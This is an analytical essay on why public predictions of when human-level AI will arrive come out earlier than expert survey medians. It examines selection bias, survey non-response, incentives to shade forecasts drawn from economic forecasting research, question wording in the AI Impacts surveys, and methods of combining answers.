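Let T be the number of years a person thinks remain until human-level AI. Suppose T follows a lognormal distribution across the field, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. This is a natural shape for estimates that can't go below zero but can be very large. The bell curve has variance s², so a larger s means more disagreement. Suppose also that a person's chance of speaking in public is proportional to T^(−k), where k measures how quickly people lose interest in speaking as their date gets further away. If k is 0, everyone is equally likely to speak.

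Multiplying a bell curve for the logarithm of T by T^(−k) gives another bell curve with the same width, but with its centre moved down by k × s². Converting back to years gives:

speakers' median = field's median × exp(−k × s²)

With a field median of 35 years, s = 0.8 and k = 0.5, the exponent is −0.32 and the speakers' median is about 25 years. That is about ten years earlier than the field median, even though nobody has misreported anything. A small difference in the likelihood of speaking is enough to produce this gap. Someone who expects AI in 10 years is only twice as likely to speak as someone who expects it in 40, because the square root of 40/10 is 2.

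The total number of speakers makes no difference. If 2% of the people who expect AI in 40 years speak publicly and 4% of those who expect it in 10 years do, the result is the same as if the shares were 20% and 40%.

The next table shows the speakers' median for other values, with the field median held at 35 years. Each column heading gives the chance that someone who expects AI in 10 years speaks in public, relative to someone who expects it in 40.

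| Disagreement in the field | 1.4 times as likely (k = 0.25) | Twice as likely (k = 0.5) | Four times as likely (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5: two thirds expect AI in 21 to 58 years | 33 years | 31 years | 27 years |
| s = 0.8: two thirds expect AI in 16 to 78 years | 30 years | 25 years | 18 years |
| s = 1.0: two thirds expect AI in 13 to 95 years | 27 years | 21 years | 13 years |

Disagreement within the field affects the median as much as willingness to speak does. If everyone expected AI in about 35 years, the median would be about the same whoever spoke. With s = 0.5, a fourfold difference in willingness to speak moves the median by only eight years.

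Real disagreement seems to be at least as wide as the illustration assumes with its s of 0.8. Under the illustration's assumptions, speakers disagree with each other as much as the whole field does, so the MIRI dataset can be used to check this value roughly. Its median prediction is 30 years away, and in Armstrong's analysis 22% are more than 75 years away. A lognormal distribution with those two properties has an s of about 1.2, though it fits the rest of the predictions only loosely.

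So selection could easily account for the whole gap that AI Impacts estimated in 2015. The calculation does not show that it did, because nobody has measured k. Measuring it would require a list of the arrival dates researchers privately expect and a record of which researchers later spoke in public.

### Who becomes an AI researcher

Selection also happens much earlier, when people choose a career. People who are optimistic about AI progress seem more likely to enter the field, and researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon seem more likely to work on it directly.

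The MIRI dataset fits this idea. For statements made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives medians of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2031 for futurists. The two groups of researchers differ by about five years among their most optimistic members and by at least 60 years among their least optimistic.

These medians come from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and 6 futurists. Most of the researchers were answering Kruel's emails, so the numbers are a poor guide to the statements people volunteer. That matters less here, because the question is whether people in different jobs hold different views.

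Career choice affects surveys and public statements alike, so it cancels out of the gap between them. Suppose well-informed people outside AI would give a median of 2070, AI researchers give 2050 in surveys, and the AI researchers who speak in public give 2040. The gap between surveys and statements is ten years, which doesn't include the 20-year difference between outsiders and researchers.

Public statements and surveys can also differ because they draw on different mixes of people. AGI researchers made 13 of the 29 recent statements from AI researchers (45%). If they are a much smaller share of the profession, the pooled statements would have an earlier median than a survey of the whole profession, even if each group gave the same dates in public as in surveys. AI Impacts tried to avoid this by comparing surveys and statements within each profession.

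AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the differences between groups to estimate how much career choice could distort expert opinion. It suggests that predicted arrival dates differ by at most about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and by another several decades between AI researchers and everyone else. Most of the distortion should be in the smaller group, because when a few optimists leave a large population to form a new field, the average view of those who stay barely changes.

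But AGI researchers might expect human-level AI sooner because they better understand the approaches that could lead to it, in which case other researchers should revise their dates. AI Impacts accepts that this explanation is hard to rule out, and also mentions wishful thinking. It adds that knowledge could move experts' predictions in either direction. If so, its upper limit on the effect of selection may be too low. For example, if knowledge made AGI researchers' predictions ten years later and selection made them 30 years earlier, the observed difference would be only 20 years.

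If knowledge of AI made people expect it sooner, experienced researchers should give earlier dates than newcomers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI is reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The result is weak evidence against the idea that insiders expect AI sooner because they know more. However, each quarter of respondents they compared contained only about 35 to 65 people, and years of ordinary machine-learning work may not teach anyone much about human-level AI.

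The other finding is evidence against a selection effect. AI Impacts' page on group differences reports that computer scientists and other academics held fairly similar views in the FHI conference survey, though AI Impacts had not examined this evidence in detail. All of these academics had chosen to attend a conference on the impacts of AGI, so even those outside computer science may have been unusually interested in AGI.

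### Who answers

Selection also affects surveys. Of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded when it wrote about optimistic experts, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers specifically. Several took place at conferences that mainly attract people who already take human-level AI seriously.

A survey can hide much of the selection in public statements if it also attracts people with early dates. In the lognormal illustration, the field's median is 35 years and the speakers' median is 25. If the survey attracts people with early dates half as strongly as public speaking does (k = 0.25), its median is about 30 years. Comparing the survey with the public statements would then show a gap of only four or five years, about half the ten-year gap between the speakers and the field.

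AI Impacts tries to avoid this in its own survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), by writing to published authors rather than people at an event about AGI. But most of these authors do not answer. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, and 10% in 2024, according to Portfolio. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts describes the 2016 rate as "somewhat higher" than the 2023 rate.

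Part of the latest fall in the response rate may come from how AI Impacts counted. Its 2023 rate left out email addresses that did not work. Including them lowers that rate to about 14%, which is the fairer comparison if the 2024 figure of 10% covers every address.

Grace and colleagues point to an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. ESPAI's response rate is reasonably good by that standard, but its answers could still be biased if the people who replied hold different views from those who didn't. If researchers who expected AI in 10 years were 20% more likely to answer than those who expected it in 40, the median in the illustration would fall by about three years.

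For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tried to give people a reason to respond that was unrelated to their opinions. In a pilot, they offered $50 to a group made up of 5% of the addresses and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered $50 to everyone.

They also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the overall sample, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

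Most of these characteristics had no significant association with what respondents believed about HLMI. The clearest exception was that respondents who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. They made up about 39% of the respondents with a known region. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise that to about 46% and make the average date less than a year earlier.

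Background is only an indirect guide to opinion. Two researchers with the same degree, employer and number of citations can disagree by 50 years about when AI will arrive, and the one with stronger views may be the one who replies to a survey. Grace and colleagues therefore asked respondents how much they had previously thought about when HLMI would arrive, and only 7.6% answered "a great deal".

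This puts a rough limit on how far enthusiasts could have shifted the median. In the worst case, everyone in that 7.6% expected AI sooner than all the other respondents, and none of them belonged in the sample. Removing them would move the median to what is now about the 54th percentile, which in the lognormal illustration is a change from 35 years to 38. A larger bias would have to come from people who had thought less deeply about the timing but still chose whether to answer based on their opinion.

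The invitation was vague, so such people had little chance to react to the questions before opening the survey. Only 15% of those who opened it left without answering anything, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. If many researchers had objected to the subject, more would probably have given up when they saw it. However, some could have recognised the survey from earlier years, and the invitation linked to previous results.

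### The critics

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and he noted that some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. If people who doubt that HLMI is possible are more likely to refuse, the survey's dates are too early.

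Nobody knows how often people refuse surveys because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't responded, and 12 people used it. One reason two of them gave was that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. AI Impacts thinks that refusals based on opinion are probably few, but 12 replies out of tens of thousands of emails are too few to confirm this.

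A commenter on a forum copy of an AI Impacts post raised a related worry, that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the whole group. This comparison concerns risk, so it offers only indirect reassurance about arrival dates.

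Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she generally does not answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She told Scientific American that people who get less email, or are keen to be heard, are more likely to reply, which would favour junior researchers. The low response from highly cited researchers fits her guess. But citations had no significant effect on the HLMI forecasts, so adding more senior people might not change the dates much.

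Her other criticism is that the six venues AI Impacts used include neither FAccT nor AIES, two leading conferences on AI and ethics. Payment and careful wording cannot correct for people who are never invited. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies. These two gaps might bias the results in opposite directions, if staff at those companies expect AI sooner than other researchers and ethics researchers expect it later.

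Grace and colleagues have some evidence that the choice of venues matters little. In 2022 they invited authors from only two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added four more venues, and the new respondents held similar opinions to the old ones. But all four were technical venues, so this is weak evidence about the researchers Mitchell had in mind.

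## Incentives to name a striking date, and incentives to hold back

Public dates can also be early because people shade them, naming an earlier year in public than they would write on an anonymous form. AI Impacts points out that writing a book takes so much effort that mostly people with a message to promote will do it, while people without one will still fill in a survey. People with a message also have the strongest motive to shade their dates.

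### Reasons to say sooner and reasons to say later

An early date can bring in money. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The Human Brain Project, which he founded, later received 1.3 billion euros of European Union funding, and 2019 passed without a simulated brain. If he had said 2070, he would have found it harder to explain why he needed the money immediately. But he may well have believed his date. People who sincerely expect early success also apply for grants, so early dates and generous funding can go together even when nobody has changed a prediction to win money.

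Fear of a rival can have a similar effect. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent machines. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the US Defense Department started a large programme. By the time the Japanese project ended in 1992, well short of its goals, some American computer scientists were saying privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get more government support. This is closer to shading, since it suggests that people said more than they believed, but it is hearsay and concerns the size of a threat rather than a date.

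An early date may also help to raise alarm and to recruit staff, who want to see the project succeed during their careers. Some readers of *AI 2027* suspected that its authors had picked a year close enough to frighten people. Kokotajlo replied that he had believed the timeline was that short, and a footnote on the scenario's front page gave the authors' somewhat later medians. Some people with later medians still defend the emphasis on early dates. They argue that governments have to act now if AI arrives in 2028, whereas an arrival in 2045 leaves them time. An author who states both the scenario and the median is not shading the date, but readers who remember only the headline will still think the forecast was the earlier year.

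Other incentives encourage people to give later or vaguer dates. One respondent to an anonymous 2020 survey on AI risk recalled two conversations with people who might be put off by high numbers. In both, the respondent gave unusually low probabilities of transformative AI within ten years, implying a later date, and only noticed afterwards. On the anonymous form, the same person felt uneasy about giving high estimates of risk but gave them anyway. This is only one person's recollection, and the form asked about risk rather than dates.

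Researchers may also worry about being proved wrong. A 40-year-old who names 2035 will probably still be working then, while one who names 2090 will never have to defend the prediction. A vague answer such as "within a few decades" is safer still. A company that opposes regulation could have reason to make powerful AI sound distant, and an official might do the same to avoid panic.

Concern about funding can also make people cautious. Older researchers remember the "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed after the field had promised too much. In their view, predicting an early date might bring in a grant this year but damage the whole field's credibility later.

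Some people who expect AI soon avoid explaining why because they think the explanation would help others build it faster. If they say nothing at all, the public record will underrepresent early dates.

Nobody can tell from a list like this whether shading makes public dates earlier or later overall, because that depends on how strong each incentive is. Economists have more evidence on the strength of such incentives than AI researchers do.

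### A contest and a reputation

Professional economists forecast growth every year, often under their own names, and find out a year later how accurate they were. Two kinds of model describe how their forecasts might differ from their honest estimates.

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, models forecasters who compete for publicity. It assumes that they all agree on the probability of every outcome. Their employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that comes from being right, which is shared among everyone who named the correct figure. The version published in 1999 attributes this publicity to occasional users of forecasts, who go to whoever did best last time, while heavy users keep track of everyone's record.

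Suppose ten forecasters in the contest all give AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2035, a 60% chance in 2045 and a 20% chance in 2055. Those who name the correct year share a $100 prize. If all ten name 2045, each can expect 60% of $10, or $6. One who switches to 2035 has only a 20% chance of being right but would keep the whole prize, and so can expect $20. Forecasters keep switching until nobody can gain by it, which happens when two name 2035, six name 2045 and two name 2055. Each can then expect $10.

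The forecasts now have the same spread as the possible outcomes, although all ten people hold identical beliefs. Four of them named a year they think is probably wrong. The median forecast is still 2045, because as many people moved their date later as moved it earlier.

Laster and colleagues' full formula adds the reward for accuracy:

expected pay = base pay − s × (x − μ)² + b × P × f(x) / n(x)

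Here x is the forecast, μ is the average of the possible outcomes, and f(x) is the probability that x is correct. P is the value of the publicity, and n(x) is the number of forecasters who chose x. The weights s and b measure how much the employer values accuracy and publicity, respectively. In the example, s is zero. A larger s moves forecasts closer to μ, and if b is zero, all forecasters name μ. When employers differ, the forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity make the most extreme forecasts.

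The second kind of model involves reputation. Suppose an employer cannot check a forecast for 20 years but wants to know which researchers are competent. Half of the researchers are competent, and of these, 80% conclude that AI will arrive after 2040 and 20% that it will arrive before. The other half are equally likely to reach either conclusion.

Out of 100 researchers, 65 then conclude "after", and 40 of those are competent (62%). The other 35 conclude "before", and only 10 of those are competent (29%). A researcher who has honestly concluded "before" will therefore look more competent by saying "after". If everyone does this, agreeing with the majority is no longer evidence of competence, but the first person to disagree still risks looking incompetent.

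Under this model, people give public forecasts close to what their peers believe. They would name late dates in a university department where most people expect AI late in the century, and early dates in a company where nearly everyone expects it by 2030.

### What the economic surveys found

Laster and colleagues tested the contest model on *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a monthly newsletter that prints dozens of named economic forecasts. From the December issues of 1976 to 1995, they took 1,197 forecasts of the following year's US growth, made by 129 firms. They sorted the firms into six categories, such as banks, industrial corporations and independent forecasters, and measured how far each forecast was from the average, called the consensus. They expected the categories with the most to gain from publicity to be furthest from the consensus.

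Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from being noticed, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Industrial corporations, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning, differed by 0.37 points. Banks also stayed close to the consensus. The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus.

The publicity can be valuable. When President Clinton nominated Laurence Meyer to the board of the Federal Reserve in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his firm had twice produced the best forecast in *Blue Chip*. Newspapers have less reason to single out the worst forecaster, because firms might then stop taking part in the survey. Someone who makes an extreme forecast can therefore gain a lot if it comes true and lose little if it doesn't.

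Staying with the consensus would usually have been more accurate. Over the whole period, the consensus beat all but one of the 38 firms with enough forecasts to compare. Four firms beat it in the first ten years and ten in the next nine, but none in both. Laster and colleagues also cite Ehrbeck and Waldmann's research on interest rate forecasts. When a forecaster went 0.1 percentage points above the previous month's consensus, the error rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 points, so more than half of the average departure from the consensus was a mistake.

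These results fit strategic forecasting, but they also fit overconfidence, the psychological explanation that Ehrbeck and Waldmann suggest. An economist who trusts an unusual theory too much may set up an independent firm and publish extreme but sincere forecasts. Laster and colleagues concede that their evidence is indirect. They compared different people in different jobs, so a selection effect could have produced the same pattern.

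The most useful result for AI dates is that independent forecasters were further from the consensus, but not reliably above or below it. Type of employer explained less than 1% of the variation once high and low forecasts could cancel out. As in the small example, competition for publicity seems to spread forecasts out without moving the middle much.

In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont tested for the effects of reputation using two decades of year-end forecasts from *Business Week*, which publishes forecasters' names. He found that as economists became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and significantly less accurate. That makes sense if younger forecasters stay near the consensus to protect their reputations and famous ones no longer need to. Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, told *The University of Chicago Magazine*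 that forecasters are not aiming for accuracy: "What they get paid for is their reputation".

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs a similar survey but keeps its respondents anonymous. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeats Lamont's test on that survey and contradicts his results. The paper attributes the conflict to a methodological difference between the two surveys, and anonymity is the obvious candidate. If established economists make radical forecasts only when their names are attached, they are probably doing it for an audience.

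This comparison is the closest the economic evidence comes to a test of shading, but the two surveys differ in more than anonymity. Their respondents are not all the same people, and *Business Week* collects forecasts once a year while Philadelphia collects them every quarter. Philadelphia's respondents also take part in surveys that name them, and someone who has already published a number may submit it again. Anonymous surveys can therefore contain shaded forecasts too. For example, an AI researcher who has told several journalists "2030" might write 2030 on a survey without reconsidering.

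### From growth rates to AI dates

AI dates differ from these forecasts mainly in how long the forecaster must wait for the result. An economist who predicts 4% growth learns the answer within about a year, but a correct prediction of AI in 2055 brings no reward until 2055. If the prize in the ten-person contest loses half its value with every decade of waiting, early dates become more attractive.

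| Year named | Probability | Forecasters if all prizes are worth $100 | Forecasters if prizes are worth $100, $50 and $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 2045 | 60% | 6 | 5 |
| 2055 | 20% | 2 | 1 |

The last column shows one of several stable outcomes, in which the average date falls from 2045 to 2042 while the median remains 2045. So a contest for publicity can favour early AI dates even though it has no such effect on growth forecasts. Penalties favour later dates, because a wrong early date will embarrass its author sooner.

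Penalties for a wrong date may be weak, however, because no official figure shows whether human-level AI has arrived. A growth forecast can be checked against the number the US Commerce Department publishes, but someone who predicted human-level AI by 2025 can say that it arrived or that the milestone meant something else. This makes an early date less risky to announce.

Laster and colleagues also discuss an alternative to their contest, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the rotating card files where journalists kept phone numbers. Reporters who want a range of views may keep calling a well-known optimist and a well-known pessimist whether or not either has ever been right. This fits AI dates better than the contest does because the speakers get attention immediately. If the hypothesis is right, they should also lean the same way for years. Legg's date of 2028 has hardly moved since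 2011, but he could have kept it because he believes it, so a consistent date doesn't show whether a speaker is cultivating a public image or has a stable opinion.

An employer's interests might give all its forecasters a reason to lean in the same direction, which neither the contest nor the Rolodex hypothesis does as described for economics. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, which found that exchange-rate forecasts favoured outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's own firm, though Ito could not tell whether this was deliberate. Laster and colleagues found no such pattern in the growth forecasts they studied, but most firms do better when the economy grows, whereas importers and exporters have clearly opposite interests in the exchange rate. AI companies are more like Ito's firms, because they need investors to expect results soon.

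### The 2019 argument over motives

In 2019, people who discuss AI risk online argued over whether predictions of early AI came largely from social and financial pressure. Critics of early dates cited Markram's funding and the Fifth Generation project as examples. They also objected to an organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, which left outsiders unable to check the claim. The organisation said that revealing those reasons could speed up development.

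The critics also thought that AI researchers punished doubters. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in 1965, he found that colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were afraid to be seen eating lunch with him. When Marcus wrote about the limits of deep learning in 2018, several researchers complained that he had no solution of his own. The critics argued that this complaint biases the debate, because if doubters may speak only when they can propose a better way to build AI, every contribution gives people another reason to expect it. One of the researchers they quoted replied that they had left out context, and that he was more sceptical than Marcus about AI arriving soon.

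The critics blamed motivated reasoning, in which someone comes to believe whatever is convenient, and did not think most people were consciously lying. A researcher who has convinced himself that AI will arrive in 2030 will also give that date in an anonymous survey, so comparing surveys with public statements would not reveal the problem.

Their opponents' main reply was that readers could learn very little from examples chosen to support one side. Someone could have collected equally striking stories about pressure to name late dates. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that pressure favours early dates overall. If it does, a determined writer has a 95% chance of finding a few good examples. If it doesn't, the chance is still 90%, because a field this large contains all sorts of behaviour. The examples should therefore raise the reader's estimate only to about 51%.

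The opponents also cited several of the best-known researchers of the time, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who were publicly saying that AGI was far away. Sceptical views sounded more scientific, and researchers worried about losing their funding if the excitement collapsed. Another opponent noted that many people who predicted early dates worked for non-profits or universities and had no product to sell. A third participant pointed out that those institutions also benefit when a new technology seems important and dangerous, because more people then ask for their advice.

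The critics argued in their defence that a court can hear a case against one party without hearing an equal case against everyone else. That is fair if the aim is to show that some pressure towards early dates exists, which both sides more or less agreed it does. But the existence of this pressure isn't enough to show that public dates are too early overall, since the critics also accepted that people faced pressure to conform to mainstream opinion, which then favoured later dates. One opponent suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying in public. Even a small survey of that kind would have been better evidence of the direction of the pressure than more anecdotes.

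Six years later, one participant who had been wary of the hype wrote that the people promoting AI, whatever their motives, had been right that others underrated it in 2019. A speaker's incentives can be a reason to trust a date less, but they don't make the date wrong.

### Anonymous and named estimates of risk

A related argument about AI risk is closer to a test of the effect of anonymity. A high risk estimate can sound as odd as an early arrival date, so we would expect people who fear ridicule to give lower estimates under their own names than anonymously.

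If anonymity freed people to give high estimates of AI risk, four anonymous surveys should all have produced high numbers, but only one seemed to. It asked 44 people who worked on long-term AI issues how likely it was that AI systems would drastically reduce the value of the future by not doing what their operators intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was 40%, which looked high beside the estimates people had published under their names. The other three surveys produced notably lower numbers.

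This is a reasonable objection to the idea that fear of ridicule has a large effect everywhere, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. One of the three surveys with lower results took place at a conference in 2008, and another questioned machine-learning researchers rather than specialists in AI risk. The third had 75 respondents from a more similar population, with a median of 10%. Its question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have produced a higher number.

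Other differences between those last two surveys could explain the 20-point gap. MIRI, whose staff gave exceptionally high estimates, employed 19% of the respondents who named an employer in the first survey and 2% in the second. The first survey's median was still 26% when MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer were excluded. The first survey also let people write in any probability, while the second asked them to choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

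Two anonymous surveys of fairly similar people can differ by a factor of three. A difference of that size between an anonymous survey and a set of named estimates would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of anonymity. The same problem affects any comparison of public AI dates with survey medians.

### A test that would show shading

A proper test would put the same question to the same kind of people in the same month and change only whether their names appear. An organiser could first ask everyone for permission to publish their answers, then randomly split those who agreed, telling half that their names would appear beside their dates and promising the other half anonymity. Without permission in advance, people with unusual views might drop out of the named group, and a difference between the groups could then reflect who answered rather than how people shade their answers when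 named.

If the named group gave earlier dates, people would be shading their answers towards early arrival. If it gave later ones, fear of ridicule or of being wrong would be the stronger influence. Equal medians would suggest that shading is small or cancels out, and the spread of answers could help distinguish the two. The contest model predicts more very early and very late dates in the named group, while the reputation model predicts more dates near the middle.

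Asking each person both ways would be less reliable, because most people would remember their first answer and repeat it. Comparing people's old public statements with their survey answers wouldn't separate shading from differences in wording or changes of mind, because the questions and the months would differ.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on AI arrival dates, though it would not need a huge survey. Suppose the anonymous group's median is 35 years away, the named group's is 25, and two thirds of the anonymous group give answers between 16 and 78 years. A survey with about 140 people in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If people disagreed as widely as they do in the MIRI dataset, each group would need about 310 people for the same chance. The 2024 round of ESPAI had more than twice as many respondents as even the larger version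 needs.

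## How wording and recording move the date

AI Impacts could treat the gap as a measure of publication bias only because it knew of no other difference between surveys and public statements. Its later surveys point to question wording as another cause. Researchers who answer the same survey anonymously in the same weeks give dates many decades apart when the wording changes.

### Every task or every occupation

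ESPAI has two questions about human-level AI. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about full automation of labor (FAOL), which exists "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for every job, people could build a machine that does it better and at lower cost. Respondents to both are told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether employers will adopt it.

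AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that some respondents get the HLMI question and others get the FAOL question. In all three rounds, the FAOL group gave much later dates, even though FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or at least at about the same time. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

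| Round | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Difference at 50% | Answers (HLMI, FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 259, 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 461, 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 1,714, 774 |

These dates come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues. Their journal version gives 2136 instead of 2138 for FAOL in 2016.

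Selection and shading can't explain the difference, because respondents got their question at random and answered anonymously. It must come from the questions themselves and what came before them. Asking about jobs instead of tasks moved the 2023 date by 69 years. By comparison, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

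Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption".
- Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also name an occupation that they think will be among the last to go.
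- People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some people may give the year when employers will actually have automated every job, despite the instruction.

Fear of disruption probably doesn't explain the whole difference. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) summarizes the raw answers from 2023. The median answers were a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years. If disruption were the only reason for the lower number, respondents would have to think there was at least an 80% chance of a major disruption to science within 50 years. The mean answers, 55% and 25%, still imply a chance of about 55%. These figures are rough because different people answered the two questions, but few researchers are likely to be that pessimistic.

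Physical work doesn't explain much either. AI research is mostly done at a desk, yet respondents in 2016 expected its automation long after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), respondents who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and the automation of AI researchers 109 years away, while those who had studied in North America put them 74 and 124 years away. When respondents in 2023 named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computing and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners and technicians.

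The second suggestion fits these results best. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of hard problems that they overlook when asked about "every task". The word "occupation" does not by itself lead to later dates, since the 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers within 10 to 13 years. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about the same four jobs before asking them about HLMI.

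*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. The 69-year difference shows how far wording can move a date, but it doesn't measure the effect of wording on the survey dates in AI Impacts' 2015 comparison, because none of those surveys asked about the automation of every job.

### Naming a year or giving a probability

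ESPAI also divides its respondents by question format. Half say how many years it will be until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half give the probability that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years, which is the fixed-years framing.

In 2023, respondents asked how many years it would be until AI had a 50% chance of having arrived gave a median answer of 20. Respondents asked for the chance of arrival within a given number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Someone with consistent beliefs who answered "20 years" to the first question would answer "50%" for 20 years to the second.

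The effect is about as large after Grace and colleagues combine each group's answers into a forecast. The forecast from respondents who named years gives HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, or by 2040. The forecast from those who gave probabilities reaches 50% after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

Asking for probabilities instead of years produced later dates in all three rounds. In 2016 this choice affected the answers to every prediction question. It also affects narrower milestones, such as when machines will be able to replace retail salespeople. In 2023, the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance of this at 50% by 2043, while about 85% of those who named years put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier. Nobody knows which way of asking gives the more accurate date, so Grace and colleagues give both equal weight.

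Public speakers usually name a year, as in "AI will arrive by 2030". They rarely choose a year first and then give its probability. Their statements are therefore more like the answers that led to 2040 than those that led to 2057. This difference could account for about seven years of the gap between public dates and the published 2047.

That warning applies to comparisons with ESPAI but not to the comparison from 2015, because none of the surveys in the 2015 comparison used the method that makes dates later. The AGI-09, FHI and Kruel surveys asked for years at set probabilities, and the other three simply asked for a date.

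A third way to ask avoids direct predictions. Suppose a researcher joined a field five years ago and thinks it has since covered 20% of the distance to human-level performance. At the same speed, the remaining 80% would take 20 years. When Grace and colleagues did this calculation for their 2023 respondents, the median was 19 years.

Robin Hanson, an economist, had earlier put a similar question to about ten AI experts and got a very different result. About half answered that their subfields had covered 5% to 10% of the distance in 20 years. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. AI Impacts thought that asking about past progress might generally produce later dates, but its 2016 survey did not seem to replicate Hanson's result. His sample was small and his conversations were informal, so the difference may have more to do with whom he asked than with how he asked.

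### From many answers to one date

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs, each a year and a probability, and AI Impacts combines everyone's answers into one forecast. It first fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability of HLMI rises over time. Then it averages the curves' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year when that average reaches 50%.

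Adamczewski tested both steps on the 2023 data. AI Impacts had used the gamma distribution, a type of curve with only two adjustable numbers, which usually can't pass through all three of a person's answers. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that matched every answer exactly. The combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

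The second step matters more, but mainly for dates far from the 50% point. Suppose three researchers give AI a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of arriving by 2040. The mean is 35%, because one confident person pulls it up, but the median is only 10%. For 2080, the same researchers give 30%, 95% and 100%. One doubter pulls the mean down to 75%, while the median is 95%. Using medians instead of means therefore makes the early part of the forecast later and the late part earlier. Somewhere in between, the two methods give the same probability. When Adamczewski analysed HLMI and FAOL separately, his settings gave 50% dates very similar to the published ones.

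A 2019 survey also suggests that such choices don't move the 50% date much. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) combines answers from 289 machine-learning researchers and reports a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, with only small variations between methods.

Averaging the years themselves would be a mistake because AI Impacts entered answers such as "never" as 100 million years. In the raw 2023 data, the mean time until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70. Three such entries among fewer than 400 answers would be enough to produce roughly that mean.

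Adamczewski's other change moves the headline date much more. He treats HLMI and FAOL as two versions of the same question and combines the answers, giving each version equal weight.

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
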